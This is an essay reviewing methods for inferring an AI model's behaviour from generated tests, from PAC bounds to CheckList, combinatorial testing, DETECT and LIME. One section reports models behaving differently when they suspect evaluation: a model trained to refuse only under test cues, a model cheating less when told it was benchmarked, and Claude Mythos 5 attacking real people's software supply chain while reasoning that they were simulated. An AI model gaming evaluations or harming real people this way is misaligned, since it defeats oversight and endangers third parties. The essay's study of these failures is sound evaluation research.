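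Being able to return the machine to its starting state is also an assumption. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* reports Moore's proof that for some machines no experiment can find the initial state, even though for any two states there is an experiment that tells them apart. This is because every input changes the state. Suppose button 0 sends states 1 and 3 to the same state, and button 1 does the same to states 1 and 2. Whichever button the tester presses first, two possible starting states lead to the same state, and no later input can show which of them the machine started in.

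Testers of language models can usually avoid this second problem by opening a new conversation. The first problem is harder to avoid, because although a chatbot's finite memory limits its number of states, the limit is far too large for anyone to try every sequence.

### Random tests

A statistical claim requires much less. Suppose an analyst has proposed a rule for a lending model, draws $n$ applicants at random, and counts a test as a failure if the model's decision differs from the rule's. If the true failure rate is $p$, all $n$ tests pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this probability to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

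$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 passes, the analyst can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent, because a model with a failure rate of 1 per cent or more would pass all 300 tests less than 5 per cent of the time. The probability that the rule is good also depends on how plausible it was beforehand, so it need not be 95 per cent. The confidence claim holds only if the analyst chose the rule before drawing the 300 applicants, since it is easy to find a rule that fits results one has already seen.

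The bound holds only for inputs from the same distribution as the tests. Suppose a model wrongly refuses everyone under 21, and 0.2 per cent of the bank's past applicants were that young. A random sample of 300 past applications has about a 55 per cent chance of containing none of them. The conclusion that the failure rate is below 1 per cent would be correct for past applicants. If the bank then launched a student account and a fifth of new applicants were under 21, the failure rate would rise to 20 per cent without any change in the model.

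Random tests can miss rare triggers even when the distribution of inputs stays the same. If one input in a million triggers a behaviour, the probability that 10,000 random tests all miss it is $(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000}\approx e^{-0.01}$, or about 99 per cent. A tester would need about three million tests for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. A chatbot that receives 100 million requests a day would receive the trigger about 100 times. Thousands of generated tests are therefore useful for estimating common behaviour, but they are unlikely to reveal rare behaviour unless the generator uses information about which inputs might trigger it.

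### Choosing the tests

Assumptions about the form of the rule can make up for having few tests. In the example with ten yes-or-no facts, suppose the analyst knows that the model approves an applicant exactly when certain conditions all hold. For each fact, the rule can require a yes, require a no or ignore it, which leaves $3^{10}=59{,}049$ possible rules instead of $2^{1024}$.

Suppose first that the analyst draws applicants at random and then picks any rule that fits all the results. A rule that is wrong about more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of applicants survives $n$ tests with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n\le e^{-\varepsilon n}$. The chance that at least one such rule survives is therefore no more than $3^{10}e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Keeping this below $\delta$ requires

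$$n\ge\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln 3^{10}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

For an error of 5 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, $n$ is about $20\times(10.99+3.00)$, or 280. An analyst who had fixed the rule in advance would need only 60 tests for the same guarantee. Choosing among 59,049 rules after seeing the results requires the other 220. This is the standard bound in probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. "Approximately" refers to the permitted error $\varepsilon$, and "probably" to the permitted chance of failure $\delta$.

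Now suppose the analyst has one applicant whom the model approves. That applicant must meet every condition. The analyst makes ten counterfactual edits, each changing one fact. If an edit turns the approval into a refusal, the rule requires the original value of that fact. Otherwise, the rule ignores it. Ten tests therefore determine the rule exactly and with certainty.

Finding the approved applicant may take longer than making the edits. If all ten facts matter and every combination is equally common, only one applicant in 1,024 gets a loan. The two approaches also have different standards of success here. The description "refuses everyone" would be wrong about only 0.1 per cent of applicants, well within the 5 per cent error allowed, although it leaves out the whole rule.

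The ten edits also depend on the assumption that the rule is an AND. At lender B, where either strength is enough, no single edit changes the approval of an applicant who has both, so an analyst who assumed an AND would conclude that lender B approves everyone. The edits also could not distinguish a model that applies the rule from lender C, which looks up the same answers in a table.

Noise causes a different kind of error. If each output has an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, all ten edits give the right answer only about 60 per cent of the time. Running each edit three times and taking the majority answer raises this to about 93 per cent. Repetition does not help if the model makes the same mistake every time.

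Random tests can check the assumption behind the chosen ones. An analyst who derived "approves everyone" for lender B could test that rule on 60 random applicants. If all four kinds of applicant are equally common, the rule is wrong for a quarter of them, and its chance of passing all 60 tests is about 3 in 100 million. The analyst can therefore use chosen tests to find a rule efficiently, then random tests to estimate how often it fails, whatever form the true rule takes.

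### Judging tests by the model they support

Software engineers commonly judge whether they have enough tests by branch coverage, the proportion of the possible outcomes of a program's yes-or-no decisions that the tests have triggered. In 1983, Elaine Weyuker proposed a standard closer to explanation, under which a test set is adequate if someone can infer an accurate model of the program from the results.

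Fraser and Walkinshaw, in *Behaviourally Adequate Software Testing*, show how the two standards differ. Their example program calculates a person's body mass index and returns one of five categories. A bug puts the boundary between "normal" and "overweight" at 21 instead of 25. Five tests, one for each category, exercise every branch but miss the bug because the program returns the right answer each time. The tests also give a reader almost no idea how height and weight determine the category.

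Weyuker's standard was impractical for decades because it required an exact model. Fraser and Walkinshaw's method, BESTEST, uses Valiant's framework to accept an approximate one. A generator produces one set of tests, and a learning algorithm fits a model, such as a decision tree, to the results. BESTEST then compares the model's predictions with the program's outputs on a second set from the same generator.

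 If the error is small enough, the first set counts as adequate.

This procedure assumes that both sets come from one fixed distribution, which is rarely true of tests that people choose for a purpose. In a later version, Fraser and Walkinshaw (2015), in *Assessing and generating test sets in terms of behavioural adequacy*, use cross-validation instead. They divide a single test set into parts, fit a model to all but one part, check it on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been left out once.

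Cross-validation cannot reveal behaviour that no test in the set exercises. In the body mass example, 76 tests that produced only "underweight" and "normal" yielded a model that scored 0.97 for accuracy, although they covered only 40 per cent of the branches. A set that covered every branch scored lower, at 0.89, because the model had more behaviour to predict. Fraser and Walkinshaw therefore search for test sets that do well on both measures, giving most of the weight to coverage.

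They tried this on 18 small Java programs, measuring how many deliberately inserted bugs the tests caught. On the five programs that return categories, BESTEST generally caught more than tests built for branch coverage. The differences were often slight on the 13 that return numbers. BESTEST's sets were also larger, usually 20 to 35 tests against 5 to 15. Size does not explain the advantage, because when random tests were added to the branch-coverage sets to make them equally large, they did marginally better than BESTEST's on only two programs.

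Tests can catch bugs without supporting an explanation. For two of the programs, Luhn and Fisher, no learning algorithm ever inferred a model that predicted the outputs, yet the tests for Fisher caught 99.7 per cent of the inserted bugs on average. Results also depend on the choice of algorithm. On a program called TCAS, test sets scored an average of 0.93 with one algorithm and 0.51 with another. Whether a test set is adequate in Weyuker's sense therefore depends partly on who or what draws the inference.

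*Improving Test Suites via Generated Specifications* (Harder, 2002) uses a related stopping rule, adding tests until the specification inferred from them no longer changes. The resulting test sets found more faults than sets of the same size with full branch coverage. But a specification can also stop changing because the generator keeps producing similar inputs. Branch coverage offers some protection against this in ordinary software, but much less in a neural network, where one test may run nearly all the code because the network performs largely the same arithmetic on every input.

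### Models that behave differently when tested

All these methods assume that the target model responds to a test as it would to any other input. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines what happens without that assumption. It calls a model evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on a signal $Z$ that carries any information about whether the model is being tested. The signal might be a phrase in the instructions or an unusual format. The model need not intend to deceive or have any concept of a test.

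Santos-Grueiro considers two hypotheses about a model, $\theta$ and $\theta'$. One might be "follows the safety rules everywhere" and the other "follows them when $Z$ indicates a test". The theorem has three assumptions:

- The evaluator sees behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
- The possible hypotheses include ones on which behaviour depends on $Z$.
- $\theta$ and $\theta'$ predict the same behaviour in every interaction the evaluator can see, and different behaviour elsewhere.

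It follows that every possible set of test results $D$ is equally probable under both hypotheses, $P_\theta(D)=P_{\theta'}(D)$, so no analysis of the results can favour either. Santos-Grueiro calls this normative indistinguishability. The proof is short because the third assumption already contains most of the conclusion. The theorem does not show that any particular model is indistinguishable in this way, or how common such models are. In practice, more tests of the same kind do not help to distinguish the hypotheses, whereas in ordinary random testing each extra pass lowers the upper bound on the failure rate.

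The paper illustrates this with a simulation in which an agent crosses a grid that contains deadly lava. Blue guardrails always surround a bridge in the tests but are present only half the time in deployment. One agent always tries to avoid the lava, while another does so only when it detects enough guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the second 0.008 per cent. In deployment, the first failed 0.024 per cent of the time and the second 48.381 per cent.

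Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour can differ between testing and use. Let $V$ be the largest difference in the probability of any action or set of actions, and $I$ the information that the signal carries about which setting the model is in, measured in natural units. If the two settings are equally likely,

$$V\le\sqrt{2I}.$$

If the signal would let a model guess the setting correctly 55 per cent of the time, $I$ is about 0.005, and the probability of any behaviour can differ between the two settings by at most 10 percentage points. A signal that identified tests with certainty would have an $I$ of 0.69, which puts the limit above 1 and so rules out nothing. If the signal carries no information, behaviour must be the same in both settings, and the 3/$n$ bound applies again. Making tests resemble real use can therefore lower the limit on this difference, which adding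 more tests cannot do.

Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to show that a model can learn such a policy. It was trained to produce a "refuse" label after one set of instructions that indicated evaluation and a "comply" label after another that indicated deployment. On new prompts, it chose the intended label every time. When the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning, it chose the intended label in only 15.9 per cent of 2,880 cases and produced no valid label in two thirds. The model had learned to respond to particular words, so a tester who varied the wording would have noticed something odd. The experiment proves that the problem is possible, but this model is a weak stand-in for one that recognises tests by their general character.

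Current models seem to recognise tests in that more general way. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 also reported. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months.

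The 96 per cent figure does not show how much Mythos 5.2's behaviour depends on being tested. If a model suspected a test equally often in ordinary use, its suspicion would not help it tell tests from ordinary use. A model can also suspect a test and still act as it would have done anyway.

Experiments that measure how awareness of being evaluated affects behaviour have had mixed results. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety evaluations with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, whereas models that behave well only when tested would be expected to do better. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's true objective or a false one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite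 directions.

In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a chance to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With the same change, the previous version, Fable 5.1, went only from 57 to 53 per cent. The post describes these results as very tentative. They may fit Hsu and Arnesen's better than they first appear to, because the added sentence states both that there is a benchmark and what it measures.

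A model can also be wrong to suspect that it is being tested. In July 2026, during one of AISI's security evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. A failed test is informative in a way that a passed one is not, because it shows that the model can behave badly in at least some circumstances.

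### What internal analysis could add

Santos-Grueiro's theorem covers only behavioural evidence. Someone who read the code of the two grid agents could see that one of them has a line that checks for guardrails, without running either in deployment. If two models give identical results on every test but would behave differently in other situations, they must differ internally, so evidence that could tell them apart exists in principle.

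There is also a practical reason to examine a model's internals. Evaluators often learn that a model suspects a test by reading its written reasoning, but models can increasingly work things out without writing them down. According to 凤凰网's account of AISI's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. Earlier models had managed problems of about six minutes at most. Suspecting a test requires much less reasoning than that, so a model could do it without leaving any written sign for evaluators to find.

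Anthropic already uses internal readouts for this purpose. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43 per cent of transcripts, and Opus 5.5 in 36 per cent. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on behaviour. Without one, readers cannot tell how far to adjust the audit's results.

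An investigator could estimate how much recognising a test affects a model's behaviour by finding the activations that represent "this is a test", suppressing them, and running the same tests again. If the model then behaved worse, its earlier good behaviour would have depended partly on recognising the test. If nothing changed, the model might behave the same whether or not it recognises a test, or the investigator might have suppressed the wrong activations or only some of the relevant ones.

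Nobody has yet shown that such methods can close the gap. Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to show that an internal feature corresponds to robust good behaviour rather than to a superficial heuristic or a habit specific to tests. Researchers also record activations on a finite number of inputs, so a mechanism that a rare trigger switches on may not show up in those recordings or in the outputs. The weights contain that mechanism whether or not anyone has triggered it, but to find it there, researchers would need to understand much more of a large network than they currently can.

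## Turning generated tests into a description of the model

Fraser and Walkinshaw infer a model of a program in order to judge a set of tests. Other engineers run tests because they want the inferred description itself. Depending on the method, the result is a list of failures, a rule for when the failures happen, or a short program that reproduces the target model's outputs. A list of failures covers only the tested inputs, whereas a rule or program also predicts what happens on other inputs, so further tests can show it to be wrong.

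### CheckList

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought the habits of software testing to models that process language. With their method, CheckList, a tester fills in a grid. The rows are skills such as vocabulary, negation, handling names and understanding the order of events. The columns are three types of test, which a model that rates the sentiment of a text can illustrate:

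- A minimum functionality test is a simple input with a known right answer. "The food is not poor" should not come out as negative.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, such as replacing one city with another in a tweet about an airline.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should push the output a certain way. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make its rating more positive.

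Invariance and directional tests make a counterfactual edit to an input and specify how the model's output should change, if at all. They compare two outputs of the same model, so the tester can run them on unlabelled text. One template can produce many tests. For example, a sentence with gaps for a negation, a verb and a noun yields 1,000 tests if the tester lists ten words for each gap, and a language model can suggest the words.

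Google's commercial sentiment model failed 76.4 per cent of one set of negation tests. It changed its answer after 20.8 per cent of location swaps and rated 34.6 per cent of tweets more positively after the tester added an insult or other negative phrase. The research model BERT was 91.5 per cent accurate on benchmark sentences that contained a negation, yet it failed 84.8 per cent of tests like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't".

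Ribeiro and colleagues also studied the people doing the testing. The team behind Microsoft's sentiment model, which already had thorough tests, spent about five hours with CheckList, thought of roughly 30 tests and ran about 20. They found many bugs they had not known about. In a more controlled study, 18 people each had two hours to test a model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. Six had no help, six had the list of skills, and six had the list and the templates:

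| Average per person | No help | List of skills | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Inputs per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Skills tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in bugs found came with the list of skills. Templates multiplied the number of inputs by about 40 but added less than one bug found per person, which is within the margin of error for groups this small. Knowing what to test seems to have mattered more than testing it many times, although Ribeiro and colleagues think some people without templates missed bugs because their examples were too similar.

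CheckList delivers failure rates, and a tester has to work out what they mean. One set of tests gave a reading-comprehension model sentences such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. These are the proportions of wrong answers:

| Question | Right answer is the woman | Right answer is the man |
|---|---|---|
| Who is a doctor? | 89.1% | 3.2% |
| Who is a secretary? | 4.0% | 60.5% |

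The wrong answer is always the person named first, so a simple preference for the first name would produce similar error rates everywhere. The table instead suggests that the model tends to choose whoever fits the stereotype. This hypothesis about the model goes beyond the failures found, but the reader has to infer it from the table, and CheckList has no step for testing it on nurses or engineers. Ribeiro and colleagues list lack of interpretability among the problems that CheckList cannot be used for directly.

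Writing the templates takes time and expertise, and Li, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Generation of Behavioral Test Cases For Natural Language Processing*, handed the job to a language model. They worked with Amazon reviews of books, music, films, toys and apps:

1. A program converts each review into numbers that reflect its meaning and sorts the reviews into five topics.
2. It picks ten reviews from each topic, avoiding near-duplicates such as "Great album" and "Five stars, great album".
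3. The language model Llama 2 breaks each review down into subtopics and writes short test sentences with a positive or negative label.
4. Another round of sorting groups the tests by theme, such as quality or customer service.
5. The tester runs the target model on all the tests and compares its results across themes.

Li and colleagues did this for four sentiment classifiers. The tests follow the data more closely than handwritten templates do, and nobody has to guess in advance which themes matter. But the result is still a profile of failures, which might show that a classifier does badly on complaints about delivery without showing what in those complaints causes the errors. The method also depends on Llama 2 labelling the tests correctly, since a mislabelled test makes a correct output look like a failure.

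### Combinations of features

Software engineers have long had to work out which part of an input caused a failure. Often the cause is a particular combination of a few values, so they use a *t*-way test set, which includes every combination of values for every set of *t* features. Covering every pair (*t* = 2) takes relatively few tests, because each test covers many pairs.

Suppose lender B, which approves anyone with a high income or a clean record, also records whether applicants have a steady job and own a home, but ignores both facts. An applicant with all four strengths gets a loan. Removing one strength at a time never changes the decision. Five tests are enough to cover every pair of values:

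| Test | Income | Record | Job | Home | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | kept | kept | kept | kept | approves |
| 2 | kept | removed | removed | removed | approves |
| 3 | removed | kept | removed | removed | approves |
| 4 | removed | removed | kept | removed | refuses |
| 5 | removed | removed | removed | kept | refuses |

No single removal can explain the refusals, because each strength is also missing from an approved application. Seven pairs of values have so far occurred only in refused applications. One is "income removed, record removed", and the other six combine a removal with something kept, such as "income removed, job kept". The tester rules out those six with three more tests. One removes only the income, another only the record and the home, and the third only the record and the job. Lender B approves all three applications. The tester then removes only the income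 and the record, and lender B refuses. The tester has now found the cause using nine of the 16 possible tests, provided that it involves no more than two values.

*Combinatorial Methods for Explainable AI* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2020) uses this kind of reasoning to explain a model's classifications. Given an object that a model has classified, the method looks for combinations of the object's features that are absent or rare outside that class. The paper's example is a tortoise classified as a reptile, in a database that describes animals by 16 features. No single feature is distinctive. For example, 79.2 per cent of the other animals also lack feathers. Pairs are more distinctive, but not enough, since 2.1 per cent of the other animals are both toothless and four-legged. Several combinations of three features occur only in reptiles, including "lays eggs, not aquatic, four legs".

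Kuhn and colleagues argue that checking combinations of features is better than listing the most distinctive single features, which here are four legs, no teeth and being the size of a cat. Their claim that many other animals have all three cannot be right on their own figures, since at most 2.1 per cent have even the first two, but a single such animal would be enough to make their point.

A bigger problem is that the example never queries a model. It compares records in a database and assumes that some algorithm has classified a tortoise as a reptile. The result is a good reason for that classification, but the algorithm might have based it on something completely different. Kuhn and colleagues present the method as a justification for users, and leave tests with people to later work.

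Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues, in *A Combinatorial Approach to Explaining Image Classifiers*, do query the model. They use BEN, a tool for locating software faults, and count a test as failing if the classifier's label changes. The procedure is much like the one for lender B:

1. A program divides the image into at most about 25 segments.
2. It makes a pairwise test set in which each segment is either visible or blacked out. For an image with 20 segments, this takes 12 tests out of 1,048,576 possible ones.
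3. The classifier labels the altered images.
4. BEN ranks the combinations that could account for the changed labels, and requests more tests until it settles on one.
5. The program blacks out only the segments in that combination and runs the classifier again.

In one example, four of the 12 tests kept the original label and eight changed it. After a few more rounds, BEN picked out segments 10 and 12, and blacking out these two was enough to change the label.

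Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried this on 50 photographs with VGG16, a well-known classifier. They obtained an image with a changed label for 44 of the photographs, using 20 to 25 runs of the classifier on average, whereas SHAP, a popular tool based on Shapley values, used 1,000. The last step checks each explanation, so it is certain to be right about its own image.

The same step also shows how far BEN's conclusions can be trusted. BEN looks for a combination that changes the label whenever it occurs. In 24 of the 44 cases, the combination changed the label when tried alone. In the other 20, the program had to black out between one and five more segments. So a cause that seemed to fit the earlier tests often failed on the next image, even though that image was another version of the same photograph. The result also does not describe how VGG16 treats other photographs. For example, finding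 that the label changes from white stork to black stork when one segment is removed does not show what the classifier looks for in storks generally.

### Learning when a program fails

To get a rule that covers many inputs, a tester can generate new inputs around a known failure and fit a readable classifier to the results. Kampmann, Havrikov and colleagues (2020), in *When Does My Program Do This?*, built a tool called Alhazen that does this. It needs at least one failing input and a grammar, which is a formal description of what inputs may look like. It then works in a loop:

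1. It uses the grammar to break each input into parts and records features such as which parts are present, how long they are and how large the numbers are.
2. It fits a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction of "fails" or "works".
3. It generates new inputs for each path through the tree, both inputs that meet the conditions on the path and inputs that break one or more of them.
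4. It runs the program on these inputs, adds the results and fits a new tree.

Kampmann and colleagues illustrate the loop with a calculator that hangs on the input sqrt(-900) but works on sqrt(4). The first tree predicts a hang for numbers below about −445. Alhazen then tests cos(-446.5), which works, so the limit in the next tree drops to about −673. After 29 rounds, the tree predicts a hang when the function is a square root and the number is 0 or less.

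The final rule improves on a list of failing inputs, and it holds for any number the grammar can produce. But the grammar requires every number to start with a digit from 1 to 9, so it cannot produce zero. The rule implies that sqrt(0) also hangs, and Alhazen cannot check this.

Kampmann and colleagues evaluated Alhazen on 25 bugs, most of them in real programs such as the search tools grep and find. Alhazen's rules correctly classified 92 per cent of separately generated inputs as failing or working. But when the researchers generated new inputs to fit the rules for failure, only 68.5 per cent failed. Many of the rules therefore left out a condition necessary for the failure. The 92 per cent figure may also be too high for inputs in general, because the classified inputs came from a generator that favoured the structure of the original failing input.

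Some of Alhazen's rules were poor because its features could not express what triggers the bug. For example, one bug in grep appears only when a search pattern matches the text, which none of the features can express. Alhazen's accuracy on this bug was 66 per cent, and more tests would not have helped much. Eberlein's *Evaluating program behavior with different Machine Learning approaches* replaced the single tree with combinations of many trees. Predictions improved significantly for five of ten programs and stayed about the same for the other five. But a combination of many trees is a worse description, because a developer can read a single tree much more easily.

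Tests can also be slow to run. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (2023) deals with aircraft simulators and a network system that takes about four and a half minutes per test. Each test gets a score, which is negative if the system fails. A fast predictor estimates the score of a new test, and the method runs the real system only if the estimate is too close to zero to tell whether the test would pass. If the predictor is typically wrong by 2, the method accepts an estimate of 8 as a pass but runs the system when the estimate is −1. A second algorithm then turns all the labelled tests into rules of the form "if these conditions hold, the system fails".

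Across 16 requirements, these rules classified 83 per cent of randomly generated inputs correctly. They identified 88 per cent of the failures, but 28 per cent of the failures they predicted were false alarms. Rules fitted to random tests identified 83 per cent of the failures, but 43 per cent of the failures they predicted were false alarms. Choosing the tests more cleverly therefore mostly reduced false alarms. The check used new inputs from the whole permitted range, so it is better evidence about untested inputs than a check on inputs that resemble known failures.

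The method also works on learned models, although none of these targets is one. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) reports decision trees that predict when trained agents fail at two standard control problems. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the trees' rules had a median precision of 98.75 per cent and found 98.9 per cent of the failures. In Mountain Car, where the agent drives an underpowered car up a hill, the figures were 96.25 and 93 per cent.

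Those numbers come from cross-validation on runs the search had already produced, so they do not cover kinds of failure it never found. The stated aim was only to explain the faults the search had detected. The rules' conditions are also hard to interpret because they refer to "abstract states", groups of similar situations that an agent may or may not pass through during a run.

*Automatic Test Suite Generation for Key-Points Detection DNNs using Many-Objective Search* (2020) has more readable conditions. Its target network marks key points in images made from 3D models, so the tester controls how each 3D model is turned and tilted. A separate tree for each key point relates the size of the network's error to those angles and to the choice of 3D model. An engineer can read from the tree the poses in which the network misplaces that point. The study treats a tree's size as just as important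 as its accuracy, because engineers find larger trees harder to interpret.

### Whether a feature should have mattered

For photographs of real scenes, nobody has a list of angles to vary. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, get their features from an image generator instead. The generator, StyleGAN, has 9,088 internal settings called channels. Many of them control one recognisable aspect of the picture, such as the height of the eyebrows, the lighting or the presence of glasses. Their tool, DETECT, uses these channels to make counterfactual edits:

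1. StyleGAN creates an image, and the target model classifies it.
2. DETECT estimates which channels affect the target model's score most.
3. It changes these channels one at a time and keeps those that lower the score by at least 40 per cent.
4. A model that can interpret images compares the picture before and after each change, and judges whether the change concerns the task. For a glasses detector, adding or removing glasses does and raising the eyebrows does not.
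5. If an influential feature is irrelevant to the task, DETECT records it as a spurious feature. If it is relevant, DETECT looks for the smallest change that flips the target model's label.

The target model should respond to relevant features and ignore irrelevant ones. A plain list of failures doesn't separate cases where it missed a relevant feature from cases where it responded to an irrelevant one. Many older generators also change several features at once, so a tester cannot tell which one affected the result.

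Chen and colleagues compared two glasses detectors that were almost indistinguishable by accuracy, with both above 99 per cent. In ResNet50, 65 per cent of the influential channels were relevant to glasses. In SWAG, which they chose for its reputation for ignoring spurious features, only 41 per cent were. SWAG responded to the width of the face and to lighting, while ResNet50 responded to eyebrow height, clothing and the style of the frames.

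Besides listing failures, DETECT identifies features that influence the target model and reports how often they do so across many generated faces, but it does not provide a rule that predicts the output for a new photograph. A feature can also count as spurious when it lowers the score without ever changing the label.

The sorting depends on the judgement in step 4. Chen and colleagues collected answers to 1,069 questions from 69 people and chose a judge whose answers agreed well with theirs. Some cases are still debatable. A detector that is less confident about thin frames than thick ones may be correctly relying on the glasses themselves, but frame style counts as irrelevant because changing it doesn't remove the glasses. StyleGAN's channels are also not perfectly separate, so an edit to the eyebrows may slightly alter the shading around the glasses.

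As a practical check, Chen and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet50 on a mixture of original photographs and corrected test images. Accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed at 99.7 per cent, while accuracy on generated images near the boundary rose from 93.5 to 100 per cent, so the failures were evidently real enough to learn from. But the generated images used to measure this improvement came from the same process as those used for retraining, so it may not extend to difficult photographs taken with a camera.

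In step 2, DETECT normally uses the target model's internals to compute gradients, which measure how the score responds to tiny changes in each channel. A black-box version has to change each of the 9,088 channels slightly, one at a time. It took about 140 seconds per image, compared with 6 for the gradient version, and the channels it chose lowered the score by an average of 0.06, compared with 0.58. Here, access to the internals made informative tests much easier to find, though the tests record only inputs and outputs.

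### Language models that choose their own tests

All of these methods need someone to define the vocabulary in advance, whether as a grammar, a set of segments or the channels of a generator. A language model can instead choose the next test and describe the result in ordinary words or code.

In 2023, Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues published FIND, a benchmark for turning generated tests into descriptions. It contains functions whose definitions the experimenters know. Some work on numbers, some on strings of text, and some imitate parts of a neural network, for example by responding to words related to a concept. Some functions also have complications, such as noise or different behaviour over part of their input range. An agent built from a language model sends inputs to a function, reads the outputs, forms a hypothesis, chooses more inputs and then writes a description. If the description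 is code, the experimenters can run it on inputs the agent has not seen and compare the outputs with the function's own.

The agents formed hypotheses and revised them when new results didn't fit, but their descriptions tended to capture a function's overall behaviour and miss local details. Suppose a function returns 3*x* + 2 but returns 0 when *x* is between 40 and 45. An agent that tries 0, 1, 10 and 100 will find the formula and have no reason to look further. Its description would score well on held-out inputs spread over a wide range, because few of them fall between 40 and 45.

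In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025), Jiayi Geng and colleagues tested whether a language model is better at working out what a black box does when it chooses its own queries. The black boxes were short programs, formal languages (sets of strings that follow a hidden rule) and mathematical equations. When the language model saw only examples of inputs and outputs, its performance levelled off with more examples and stayed below that of ideal Bayesian inference, which makes the best possible use of each example. The model did better when it could also submit its own inputs, because it could try edge cases and correct its hypotheses.

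Part of the benefit came from the model choosing its own queries. When Geng and colleagues gave one model's queries and results to another model, the second model gained less than it would have from making its own queries, probably because a good query tests the model's current hypothesis, and the second model may have a different one. Choosing queries also reduced two common errors: assuming a more complicated function than the evidence called for, and overlooking results the model had already seen.

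Current language models are far more capable than those in either study, so the scores are a poor guide to what an agent could infer today. The advantage of choosing queries is a more reliable finding, since it does not depend only on the language model's skill. As with the rule about ten facts, a few well-chosen edits can replace hundreds of random tests. Both studies also used simple targets with exact definitions, whereas a trained network may have no short definition to find.

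### Programs as explanations

When the description is code, anyone can check it by running it. Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that meets some requirement, and here the requirement is to reproduce the target model's outputs. Since a long enough program can reproduce any finite set of results, the search also has to reward brevity. A simple version picks the program *P* with the lowest value of

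$$\text{errors}(P)+\lambda\times\text{length}(P),$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of each additional piece of program.

Suppose the tester has results for eight of the 16 possible applicants to the version of lender B that records four facts, and the lender refused two of the eight. Let length be the number of facts a program mentions, so that a program's total is its number of errors plus $\lambda$ times its length. "Approve everyone" has length 0 and makes two errors, for a total of 2. "Approve if the income is high or the record is clean" has length 2 and makes no errors, for a total of $2\lambda$. The search chooses this correct rule over "approve everyone" only if $\lambda$ is below 1. If $\lambda$ is above 1, it chooses "approve everyone", which is wrong about every applicant the lender refuses.

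The eight remaining applicants then serve as the check. Lender B refuses two of them, so "approve everyone" gets 75 per cent right and the correct rule gets 100 per cent. A program that only stored the first eight results would return nothing for these applicants. Held-out outputs can thus expose a program that fits the original tests perfectly by memorising their results, but they cannot rule out that lender B is itself a complete stored table, as lender C is.

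Abhinav Verma and colleagues applied program synthesis to trained controllers in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They trained a neural network to drive a car in a racing simulator, then searched for a short, readable program whose actions stayed close to the network's. The resulting programs could drive more smoothly than the networks and transferred more easily to tracks not used in training. This is useful for building a good driver, but a program that succeeds on a track where the network fails no longer describes the network.

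## Feature attribution as a form of testing

LIME and KernelSHAP, the best-known black-box attribution methods, generate altered versions of an input and run the target model on them. They then fit a weighted sum, about the simplest program a tester could choose, to the model's outputs and report the weights as the features' scores. The scores therefore summarise behavioural tests, although users rarely see the tests.

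### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to explain one prediction at a time:

1. LIME divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
2. It makes altered copies by deleting random words or greying out random patches.
3. It runs the target model on every copy.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is smaller the more the copy differs from the original.
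5. It fits a weighted sum of a few parts to the outputs, so that errors on the closest copies count most.

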